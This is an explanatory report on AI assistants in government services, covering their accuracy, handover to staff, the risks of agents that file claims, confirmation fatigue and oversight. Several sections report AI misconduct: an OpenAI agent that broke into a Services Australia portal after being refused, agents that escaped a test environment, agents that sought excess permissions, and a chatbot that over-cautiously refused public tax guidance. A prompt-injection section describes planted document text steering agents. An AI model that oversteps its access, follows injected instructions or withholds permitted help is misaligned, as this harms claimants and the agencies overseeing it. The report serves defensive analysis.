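# AI assistants that act and advise in public services: reliability, handover to staff, and advice on fraud and cyber incidents

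## Public-service assistants today and how often they answer wrongly

An AI assistant in a public service is a program that lets people deal with a government body by typing ordinary sentences. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Governments used chatbots long before language models, but the older ones matched keywords to replies that staff had written. A language model composes a new reply each time, so it can handle questions nobody foresaw, but it can also give the public answers that no official has read. Since 2023, public bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore have introduced such assistants for the public, and some now plan to have them submit forms and change records as well as explain the rules.

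A warehouse worker in England who has just lost her job might ask an AI assistant what she can claim. An *answering assistant* can name the benefits open to her, list the documents she needs and link to the form, but it changes nothing outside the conversation. An *agentic assistant* can also take steps for her, such as submitting the form or changing the address on her record. It does this through *tool calls*, which are requests from the language model to other software to look something up or do something. Answering assistants also make tool calls, for instance to search a department's web pages, but only an agentic assistant can make calls that change something outside the conversation, such as filing her claim.

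Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, normally runs from the date of the claim, and officials backdate it only in limited circumstances. If a wrong answer leads her to wait two months before claiming, she will probably lose most of two months' payments permanently. Her question is therefore *high-stakes*, meaning that an error could make someone lose money, an entitlement, legal status or safety, and would be hard to undo.

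Suppose she adds that her landlord wants her out by Friday and that she has no money left for food. Her case now needs a member of staff. *Escalation* is the decision to pass a case from the assistant to a person, and *handover* is the transfer that follows, which involves connecting the user to that person and passing on information about the case. Either can fail on its own. For example, an assistant may correctly decide to escalate her case but then give her a phone number that nobody answers.

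### What is in use

GOV.UK Chat, an answering assistant, has the fullest public record of these systems. The Government Digital Service, which runs the UK government's main website, switched it on in the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. The service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000 that month, so the potential audience is much larger. *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026) lists real questions, including one close to the warehouse worker's, about financial help for someone who is unable to work. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), still describes the tool as experimental and warns users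 to double-check its answers.

The Government Digital Service plans to introduce "agentic answers" in March 2027, according to its roadmap. The model will search, examine the results and search again before it replies. This may well produce better answers, but users would still have to submit their own claims, so the plan is more limited than the name suggests. Beyond this, the roadmap says only that the new architecture will leave room for further agentic capabilities over time.

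The government's employment assistant is meant to go further. Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models also power GOV.UK Chat, announced in January 2026 that the government had chosen it to help build an agentic system for jobseekers. The assistant is meant to give personal career advice, help people find training, route them to the right service and remember earlier conversations. Users are to be able to control what it remembers or opt out. The announcement describes the supplier's aims and reports no results. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* described the assistant as entirely optional, with a pilot expected later in 2026. The Government Digital Service has since reported a first pilot of an AI assistant that helps 16 to 24 year olds explore careers and take next steps such as applying for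 a job or an apprenticeship. This pilot is probably linked to Anthropic's project, but the Government Digital Service's roadmap does not name the supplier. In November the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) announced that central government engineers would build further AI tools for young jobseekers with Liverpool City Region.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that makes America.gov the single entry point to federal services online. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the order allows transactions where the law and the technology permit, and leaves each agency in control of its own records. It covers public-facing services that reach more than 100,000 users in twelve months,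 but exempts tax filing and some national security services. At launch, America.gov only gave information. When the conservative outlet Blaze News tried it on unemployment benefit for *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), the site used the person's general location and returned a link to the state's claims page. Reports disagree on when it will do more. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* puts Medicare enrolment and passport applications in 2027, while ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) puts Medicare enrolment and passport renewal before the end of 2026. Engadget also noted an unresolved tension between the site's promise not to keep people's messages and the personal data that Medicare enrolment requires.

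Singapore's chat.gov.sg entered its final pre-release phase on 3 July 2026. It answers in any of the country's four official languages, drawing on official websites and linking to them. The agencies behind it told CNA that it does not replace helplines or officers (*Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*). GOV.UK Chat does not translate, because the British government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. The US Department of Veterans Affairs began beta testing a chatbot on its "Contact Us" page in 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year*. The chatbot directs veterans to information about benefits and services, has no live connection to staff, and carries a warning against emergency or medical use. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight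 Constabulary in Britain introduced an assistant called Bobbi in November 2025 for non-emergency questions. It answers from material that the two forces supply and can pass a conversation to a human operator.

Apart from the employment assistant, these assistants only answer questions, so they have had little chance to take wrong actions. Nearly everything published about their mistakes concerns wrong answers.

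### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. Software first finds relevant passages in a fixed collection, and the language model then writes an answer from those passages rather than from what it learned in training. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the system's parts, and each part can introduce its own errors.

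Before the assistant takes any questions, engineers filter GOV.UK's pages by their metadata (labels such as the type of document) to favour authoritative, up-to-date guidance, and they remove pages that contain personal information. They then split each page into sections and keep the headings attached, so that a paragraph about savings limits still includes the name of the benefit. If the filter drops the only page on an unusual situation, or a page is out of date, no later step can correct the problem. Splitting can also put a rule and its exception in different sections, so that only the rule may reach the model.

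The next step is retrieval. An embedding model, here Amazon's Titan, turns every section and every question into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software picks the sections closest to the question. A user who types "I got laid off" can therefore get a page about redundancy that contains none of those words. The software then ranks the sections again, using the type of document to move current and more relevant guidance up the list.

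However, the pages closest in meaning to a question are not always the ones a person needs, and the Government Digital Service acknowledges that some edge cases remain. The warehouse worker, for example, may be eligible for two benefits: Universal Credit, which depends on household income and savings, and New Style Jobseeker's Allowance, which depends on the National Insurance contributions she has paid while working. If the search returns only pages about Universal Credit, and she has more savings than it allows, she will come away believing that she can get nothing, even though everything she read was true and she may still qualify for the other benefit.

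GOV.UK Chat's question router uses a language model to sort incoming messages. The model makes a tool call to choose from a fixed set of response strategies, including ones for greetings, requests for advice, and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer. GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, so it matters a great deal how the router separates requests for advice from questions that guidance can answer. "Who can claim Jobseeker's Allowance?" can be answered from guidance, while "Should I claim it now or wait for my last pay packet?" asks for advice, but people who have just lost a job do not always keep these kinds of question separate.

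Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the British consumer group Which?, ran into this problem in a small hands-on test, which she describes in *Government launches AI chatbot*. She asked twice how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and the tool refused both times. On her third attempt, she got a message that the response did not meet the tool's content guidelines. She then rephrased the question to ask about reducing the value of an estate for inheritance tax purposes, and still got no answer. GOV.UK publishes plenty of guidance on inheritance tax, including the rules on gifts, so a cautious router, or a cautious check later in the process, can withhold information that the government already makes public.

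At the generation step, the model receives the retrieved sections in a structured format, with instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance, cite the pages it uses and give a partial answer where the guidance does not cover the whole question. The familiar failure at this step is *hallucination*, in which the model confidently states something false. The model may also merge two sets of conditions, or leave one out.

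Which? mostly found omissions. Asked about tax on rental income, GOV.UK Chat correctly explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits of £2,500 and £10,000 and the 5 October deadline for registering. It left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense, and that new digital reporting rules had applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When Flanagan asked about the digital rules directly, she got a detailed answer with thresholds and dates. The guidance was in the collection, but she had to know already that the rules existed to get it, and a new landlord might not know that.

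One set of checks blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and a second examines the finished answer before the user sees it. Making a check stricter lets fewer bad answers through but also stops more good ones. The checks also add to the wait. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in testing, and users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster ones. Streaming, which would shorten the wait by showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, is on the roadmap for March 2027. A check that reads the whole answer would then finish after the user had already read part of it. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) acknowledges that streaming means redesigning some of the safeguards.

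These safeguards are poorly suited to catching answers based on the wrong page. The engineers' six criteria of quality are *groundedness* (the answer strictly follows the retrieved pages), relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. An answer can meet the groundedness criterion even if the retrieved page is the wrong one. For example, if the system retrieves the rules for the wrong benefit, a model that follows its instructions will explain those rules clearly and include a link.

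### The pilot results and what "accurate" meant

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat with the public twice. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people with iPhones asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

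The standard behind the 90% is fairly strict. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and they count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards of GOV.UK's own published content. Many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with some parts of a question and missed others, so the figure doesn't mean that one answer in ten contains a falsehood. But for the warehouse worker with savings, an answer that omits Jobseeker's Allowance does as much harm as one that wrongly says she can't have it. A single percentage for all topics also doesn't show how many of the failures would have cost someone money.

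The accuracy figure is best read alongside the share of questions answered, because an assistant can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. If the 90% applies to the questions that received an answer, then out of every 100 questions within scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 got none. In the first pilot, ambiguous wording had left some people without an answer, so the engineers had the assistant ask clarifying questions, which is a better fix than lowering the standard an answer must meet. The Government Digital Service reported the same level of performance after the soft launch. At that rate, the first 15,000 questions would have produced roughly 1,300 wrong or incomplete answers, or somewhat fewer, since not every question was in scope.

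The rise from 76% to 90% is good evidence that the service got better, but it doesn't show how much any one change contributed. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, and the published figures give no way to separate the two. The users also changed between the pilots. Volunteers who install a test version of an app on an iPhone are presumably more comfortable with technology than the general public, and perhaps ask clearer questions.

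The satisfaction figures call for more caution than the accuracy figures. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The list of methods for the app pilot mentions 45 survey responses, and 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those percentages. If the figures come from those responses, four or five different replies would have moved either one by about ten points. The accuracy figures are based on larger samples. Reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and checked the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app.

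The operator, the Government Digital Service, ran these pilots, set the standard, organised the marking and published the results. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and it has been more open than most operators, even disclosing that its first benchmark was 76%. Still, some of its claims are hard to assess. It states that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but doesn't give their scores. It also reports that the safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the system (trick it into a harmful or inappropriate reply), but that count can include only the attempts that somebody noticed. A language model does part of the marking, which makes it possible to test every change quickly. However, it may miss the same things as the model it marks, which is a good reason to keep the human experts.

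### Whether official sources solve the problem

GOV.UK Chat is restricted to official pages, on the assumption that this will lead to fewer mistakes than a general assistant makes. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has tested general models from several companies, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, on questions about government services. Its benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, contains more than 22,000 software-generated questions that resemble those citizens ask, such as how to apply for Universal Credit, each matched to an authoritative answer from GOV.UK.

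They judged the models generally accurate but highly variable, with a long tail of badly wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced the claim that someone caring for an orphaned child can get Guardian's Allowance only if they are the guardian of a child who has died. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which would lead a parent to pay for unnecessary proceedings. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman in Scotland included a maternity grant that is not available there. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without first checking the charity's legal form, which determines which return is due and when.

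All of these examples come from small models that anyone can download, and stronger models have appeared since. This makes the examples weaker evidence about the best assistants of late 2026, but they are still relevant to what governments may buy. The Open Data Institute also found that smaller models often matched large commercial ones at lower cost, and recommended that public bodies consider them. But a model that does about as well on average and occasionally invents an eligibility rule is a poor choice for someone whose income depends on that rule.

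The institute also found that some models buried the answer in unrelated material. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the answers more concise, and fell again when they supplied examples of answers to imitate. The institute concludes that models do not prioritise GOV.UK's information when shortening answers. Longer answers may also be more accurate because they have room for more of the conditions that an official page lists. Either way, a department that asks its supplier for shorter answers should measure accuracy again afterwards. These results can't be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90% figure, because the questions and the marking were different.

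Restricting a chatbot to official material does not guarantee correct answers either. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that used Microsoft's technology and drew on the city's own business guidance. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, by Colin Lecher of the news site The Markup, showed in March 2024 that the chatbot told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. City or state law forbids all three. Mayor Eric Adams's administration added warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would scrap it to save money. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so the case is a poor guide to current error rates. It still illustrates a problem with disclaimers, which leave the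 checking to business owners who used the chatbot because they did not know the law.

In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder describes sending the chatbot 37 questions soon after its launch. The chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Many, but not all, of its answers were right. When asked about chest pain and a numb arm, it said to call the emergency number before doing anything else. When asked about a toddler who had swallowed pills, it put the poison control line first. Its Spanish answers matched the English ones. Where federal pages on vaccines and autism contradicted each other, it quoted both and pointed out the conflict.

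In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a dose of the hepatitis B vaccine. A federal judge paused that change on 16 March 2026, which put the recommendation back in force while the government appeals. Gounder asked the chatbot about the newborn dose in three ways, and each time the answer followed the December documents and left out the court order. When she asked how it chooses between pages, it replied that it prefers the agency in charge of a programme, then the most recent official source. A language model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but the hepatitis answers fit that rule. The answer to her insulin question instead relied on older information. It described a voluntary scheme from 2021, in which only participating Medicare drug plans capped the price at $35 a month, and missed the 2022 law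 that extended the cap to all of them.

Thirty-seven health questions from one doctor cannot establish an error rate, and she chose some of them because the official position was in dispute. In the hepatitis B answer, the error came from the source. The model correctly reported an official page that no longer described the rule in force, so a more capable model with the same sources and the same preference for recent pages would probably have given the same answer. GOV.UK Chat also ranks current guidance higher and uses only what departments have published. If a court overturns a benefit rule on Monday and the department updates its page on Friday, someone who asks on Wednesday will get the old rule and a link to the official page that still states it.

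## What changes when the assistant can act

If an assistant that only answers questions relies on an outdated page, a claimant's benefits stay the same until she does something herself. An agentic assistant using the same page could fill in a claim under the old rule and submit it for her. She might never open the page, and the mistake would be in a government record under her name.

### One claim, from request to effect

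No government assistant described so far files benefit claims, so this example is hypothetical. The warehouse worker types, "I lost my job on Friday, can you sort out my benefits?" She has £18,000 in savings, and her last wages arrive next week. The assistant must complete eight steps to act on her message.

First the assistant has to work out what she wants. "Sort out" could mean explaining the options, preparing a claim or sending one, and "benefits" could mean Universal Credit, New Style Jobseeker's Allowance or both. Her savings put her above Universal Credit's £16,000 limit, so if the assistant settles on Universal Credit, it can carry out every later step correctly and she will still get nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), jointly written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists misread intentions as a common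 risk when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined. Asking her one question would usually resolve this.

The second step is to check who is typing, whether that person may make this change, and whether the assistant may make it for her. A former partner who knows her date of birth and National Insurance number might pass a weak identity check. Someone who has logged in properly may still have no right to change another person's details. The assistant often has wider access than any of its users because it serves all of them. When someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to do what they could not do directly, security specialists call the program a "confused deputy". The agencies also warn against checking permission only at the start of a session. If she logs in at a library and walks away, the next person at the keyboard can act with her permissions.

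Third, the model chooses a tool based on written descriptions of each one. If a message is vague, the model can confuse "start a claim" with "report a change". According to the agencies' guidance, poor or misleading descriptions make the choice unreliable, and models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

The fourth step is filling in the form, which requires the date her job ended. That could mean her last shift, the last day of her contract or the date on her dismissal letter. If she never gave a date, the model may enter a plausible one in the right format, which will pass every automatic check. On an ordinary web form, she would have had to look up the date before she could continue.

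At the fifth step the assistant asks her to confirm. If the screen shows fifteen entries and a button, she could easily miss the one wrong date. She also needs to know what the entries will lead to, which a list of field values doesn't show. Universal Credit counts wages that arrive during a monthly assessment period, and the first period starts on the day of the claim. For someone who qualifies, claiming just before the last payday can therefore reduce the first payment.

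When the assistant submits the claim, the department's system may accept it but fail to reply in time. The assistant could then create a second claim by trying again, or give up and leave the claimant believing she has none. Engineers usually deal with this by giving each request a unique number, so that the receiving system recognises a repeat.

The seventh step is to check the result. Confirmation that the department's system received the form doesn't establish that it recorded a valid claim. A better check is to read the record back and compare it with what she approved. Last, the assistant tells her what happened. "Your claim is in" might describe a saved draft, a form awaiting an identity check or an accepted claim. If the message leaves out an appointment she still has to attend, she may miss it and lose the claim.

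### Why a wrong action does more harm than a wrong answer

Someone who gets a wrong answer from an assistant still has to act on it herself, which gives her a chance to notice the error. She may follow the link, talk to a friend, or reach a question on the form that doesn't fit what the assistant told her. An agentic assistant is meant to spare her the form, so it removes most of these chances, and she may first learn of an error weeks later from a letter refusing her claim.

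By then it may be too late to repair the harm. An official can change an address back in a minute, but a letter with a seven-day deadline has already gone to the old flat. Money paid into the wrong account may be gone. Even where an official can reverse the entry, that does not undo the consequences of the rent she could not pay in the meantime.

Errors also accumulate, so a low error rate per step can still leave many claims with a mistake. As an invented example, suppose each of the eight steps goes right 98% of the time, independently of the others. All eight then go right about 85% of the time (0.98⁸), so roughly 15 claims in 100 contain an error. If a check after every step catches half of the errors and the system corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and about 92% of claims are fully correct (0.99⁸).

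The assumption of independence fails in several ways, not all of which lower the overall success rate. Errors can cluster in difficult cases, such as a claimant with no fixed address or a name that two departments spell differently. With 98% success at each step, the overall rate could be between 84%, if no claim contains two errors, and 98%, if all the errors fall on the same few claims. The 85% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the lowest possible rate for claimants as a whole. Claimants with difficult cases have a much lower chance of success than this average.

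Independence matters more for the check. If a second language model reads the same conversation and also takes "benefits" to mean Universal Credit, it will pass the form. A check like that may catch half of all typing errors but almost none of the misunderstandings, which do the most damage. Later steps can also treat an early error as evidence. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes parts of a system accepting another part's invented output as true. If the model makes up the date her job ended, that date goes onto the form and into the record, and the final check correctly reports that the two match. Comparing the date with the payroll data her employer sent to the tax authority would catch the error.

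### What to let the assistant do

A department can prevent much of this harm by deciding in advance what the assistant can do. With read-only access, the assistant can look up her record but not alter it, so the worst direct outcomes are a wrong answer and a leak of private information. Write access also makes the harms described above possible.

A middle option is for the assistant to draft the form and for her to read and submit it herself. This keeps most of the saved effort and gives her back the chance to notice a mistake, provided she reads it. But when a benefit runs from the date of the claim, a person who wrongly thinks the draft has gone in loses money every day, so the screen has to make clear that nothing has been submitted yet.

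Where the assistant may submit, it also matters whether an action can be undone. The agencies recommend classifying every action by its likely impact and by how hard it is to undo, and requiring human approval for those with a high impact. They add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the example, an agent that made this decision itself could misunderstand her request and act on it without giving anyone the chance to correct the mistake.

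Limits on money, time and volume cap the damage from a mistake even if nobody foresaw it. A department could let the assistant pay a passport fee but nothing larger, end its access when the task is finished, or wait two days before sending money to new bank details. Permissions that users set in advance are less dependable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that such permissions may not fit a later situation. For example, an assistant with a standing instruction to keep a user's address up to date could wrongly change it when she spends a week at a friend's home.

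The six agencies, which include Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Booking an appointment or saving a draft CV fits that description, but a benefit claim does not. The guidance is based on scenarios and expert judgement, not measured failure rates, so a department with good evidence from a pilot could reasonably depart from it. The employment assistant Anthropic has described, which gives career advice and routes people to services, could do most of its work within the guidance.

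### Whether people read what they confirm

Asking the user before every action may be less safe than it looks, because people who see many such requests may stop reading them. The confirmation then protects nobody, but still appears to show that the user agreed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between approving actions one by one and handing the decision to an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control.

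The largest body of evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

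These results call for some caution, because Anthropic was making the case for switching these prompts off and the testers had no work of their own to lose. Still, the difference between 17% and 5% supports the objection. The 17% is perhaps more troubling, because about five in six approved the dangerous command even before fatigue had much time to set in. Showing fewer prompts would not have helped them, since it is hard to tell from a bare command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same two problems among 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Some reports fell into both groups.

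A claimant would see two or three confirmations, not hundreds, so the decline over a long session applies only weakly to her. But years of cookie banners have given her the habit of clicking through prompts, and she knows less about benefit rules than a programmer knows about commands. The content of the confirmations therefore matters more for her than how often they appear.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

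| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

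Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence worked better than showing the full log by about 8 percentage points, but this advantage is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed. Each volunteer made only twelve decisions, so the experiment did not test the effect of fatigue. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made volunteers more alert than a claimant who expects no unsafe requests.

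For the warehouse worker, a useful screen would show that the assistant is about to claim Universal Credit from today, that she has reported £18,000 in savings, that people with more than £16,000 normally cannot get it, and that nobody has yet claimed Jobseeker's Allowance for her. She could judge this without knowing what any field means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking how hard the action is to undo, letting the user edit it as well as accept or refuse it, and pausing if the user does not respond. A system that went ahead without a response would be dangerous for someone whose phone battery had died.

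Asking users to approve a whole plan once may also work better than asking at every step. Users of Anthropic's tool rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. However, users approve a plan before its details exist, so the final submission still needs its own confirmation.

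A department should also not assume that repeated approval shows growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work. A service that relaxed its checks for users who always click "yes" would be relaxing them for the people least likely to read what they are approving.

### Instructions hidden in letters and emails

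A language model receives everything as text: the department's instructions, the user's request, and the contents of any document it opens. It can't reliably tell which of these it should follow. Someone can exploit this weakness through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a document, message or web page so that the AI system wrongly treats it as an instruction. If the assistant only answers questions, the usual result is a false or misleading reply, but an assistant that can act may carry out the instruction.

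Public services are unusually exposed to planted text because the people who use them often have to submit documents written by others. The warehouse worker might upload her dismissal letter, a notice from her landlord, a bank statement and an email from her former employer. She may not see everything that the model reads in them. The person who planted the text needs no access to the government's systems and no contact with the assistant, because the worker logs in and uploads the document herself. An identity check does not prevent this, since she is who she says she is.

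The confirmation screen may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to put the raw invoice data into the file. When the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file, the tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. Similarly, a benefits claimant might ask the assistant to send her landlord proof that she has claimed, and approve an attachment that also contains her medical details. To spot the problem, she would need to know how the assistant had put the attachment together.

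Protection against such attacks has improved greatly. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts (72 scenarios, each repeated ten times) succeeded against its three latest models with the automated check switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with a comparable check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. The attacks had been tuned to defeat an older Claude model. But fraudsters who target a national benefits system can keep adjusting their text until something works, and a success rate too small to appear in 72 scenarios could still affect many people in a service that reads millions of letters.

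It is therefore safer to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to limit what it can achieve. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separating agents with different functions and taking account of how trustworthy each data source is. One part of the system could read her landlord's letter and extract the date and the rent, but not change or send anything. Another part could submit forms without seeing the letter. A change of bank details could require her to log in again, whatever instructions a document contains. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where the contents of a file came from and can block an action. For one agent, it cut the share of tests that ended in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, but 5% would still be far too high for a service that moves money.

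### Whether the assistant takes over decisions that belong to officials

An assistant makes choices even when it works as intended. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that agents inherently make "discretionary micro-decisions" about which information to include and how to present it, and that this threatens the legitimacy of public bodies. Laws assign many judgements to officials, who answer to ministers, courts and ultimately voters. If an assistant makes one of those judgements while carrying out a task, it has been made by software instead of by someone with the authority to make it.

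In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) support this argument with older research on why officials need some discretion. No rulebook covers every case, so staff have to interpret the rules. They also differ in outlook, so one official's harshness or leniency is offset by a colleague's. If thousands of cases pass through the same model, that variety may disappear, and any bias in the model will affect everyone in the same way.

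Suppose the warehouse worker actually resigned, because her employer moved her to night shifts and she had nobody to look after her children. Someone who leaves a job voluntarily without good reason can lose benefits for a time, and an official decides what counts as a good reason. If the assistant enters "left voluntarily" and shortens her explanation to "unhappy with new hours", the official still makes the legal decision, but sees a weaker case than the one the worker described.

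Ordinary forms also squeeze her story into someone else's categories, as when a drop-down menu offers four reasons for leaving a job. Schmitz and Bryson similarly note that earlier computer systems already moved discretion from front-line staff to a small number of system designers and data analysts. This weakens any claim that agents bring something wholly new. But a menu is the same for everybody, an official approved it, and a lawyer can read and challenge it. A model's summary may differ for two people with the same story, and no official chose the wording. The argument about agents therefore holds for free text and for judgements about relevance, but it has little force for her name, her address or the date of her last wage.

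The argument also fits some assistants better than others. Rystrøm and colleagues' examples, helping with compliance and compiling evidence for policy documents, involve an agent that works inside an organisation. An assistant for the public mostly makes choices that the claimant would otherwise have made herself, such as how to explain why she left. A volunteer at an advice centre makes the same choices when helping her with the form, but the volunteer is on her side, while the government assistant comes from the body that will decide her claim. That seems the more serious concern for a public assistant, and "discretion" does not quite describe it. Keeping her explanation in her own words, and showing her any summary before it goes to an official, would address much of this concern.

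Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI makes responsibility disappear only where somebody designed the system or the institution badly. They set three conditions: clear lines of human accountability, staff who can verify that the system works correctly, and no use of AI where it weakens the institution's legitimacy or long-term stability. These conditions are reasonable but hard to meet. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* and heard that oversight units typically step in at particular events, such as a new project or feature, and do not keep watching afterwards. Six interviews in one country can't establish how governments in general behave. But approval at launch is poorly suited to software whose choices vary from case to case, and when an assistant connects several departments, it is even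 harder to say who should monitor it.

### When developers' own agents went too far

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, in an email that staff noticed only the next day. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information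 Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* also reports that in July OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has described milder examples from its own offices. One agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another, after a failed upload, tried to publish an internal report on a public website. The company's automated check stopped both actions.

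These incidents provide little evidence about how often a tightly restricted public assistant would overstep. The agent in the Medicare case could use the internet freely and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A government assistant with four permitted tool calls, none of which can run code or open an arbitrary website, has no comparable way into another agency's computers.

In the Australian case, the agent looked for a way around a refusal. The same behaviour makes agents useful when a page fails to load. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes it as normal after a user denies permission, and adds that an agent can respect every permission and still exceed its task. A benefits assistant that fails to change an address through the proper form might enter the new address in a complaint form it is also allowed to use. Telling the model to stay within its task is therefore a weak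 safeguard, and the department's own systems have to block whatever the assistant should not do.

They also have to record what the assistant did. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. The agency learned of the breach from the developer, nearly three months after it happened. If an assistant put the wrong date on a claimant's form, no developer would be searching old logs for her.

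## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Before a department lets an assistant submit claims, it needs to know how often the assistant will get them wrong. Developers usually report an average success rate on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results. GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy is the same kind of figure, but it measures answers rather than actions. An average shows how many attempts fail but not which ones, so the department can do little to prevent those failures.

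### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a department tests two agents on ten kinds of claim, and both average a 90% success rate. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind. Agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, which covers people with no fixed address.

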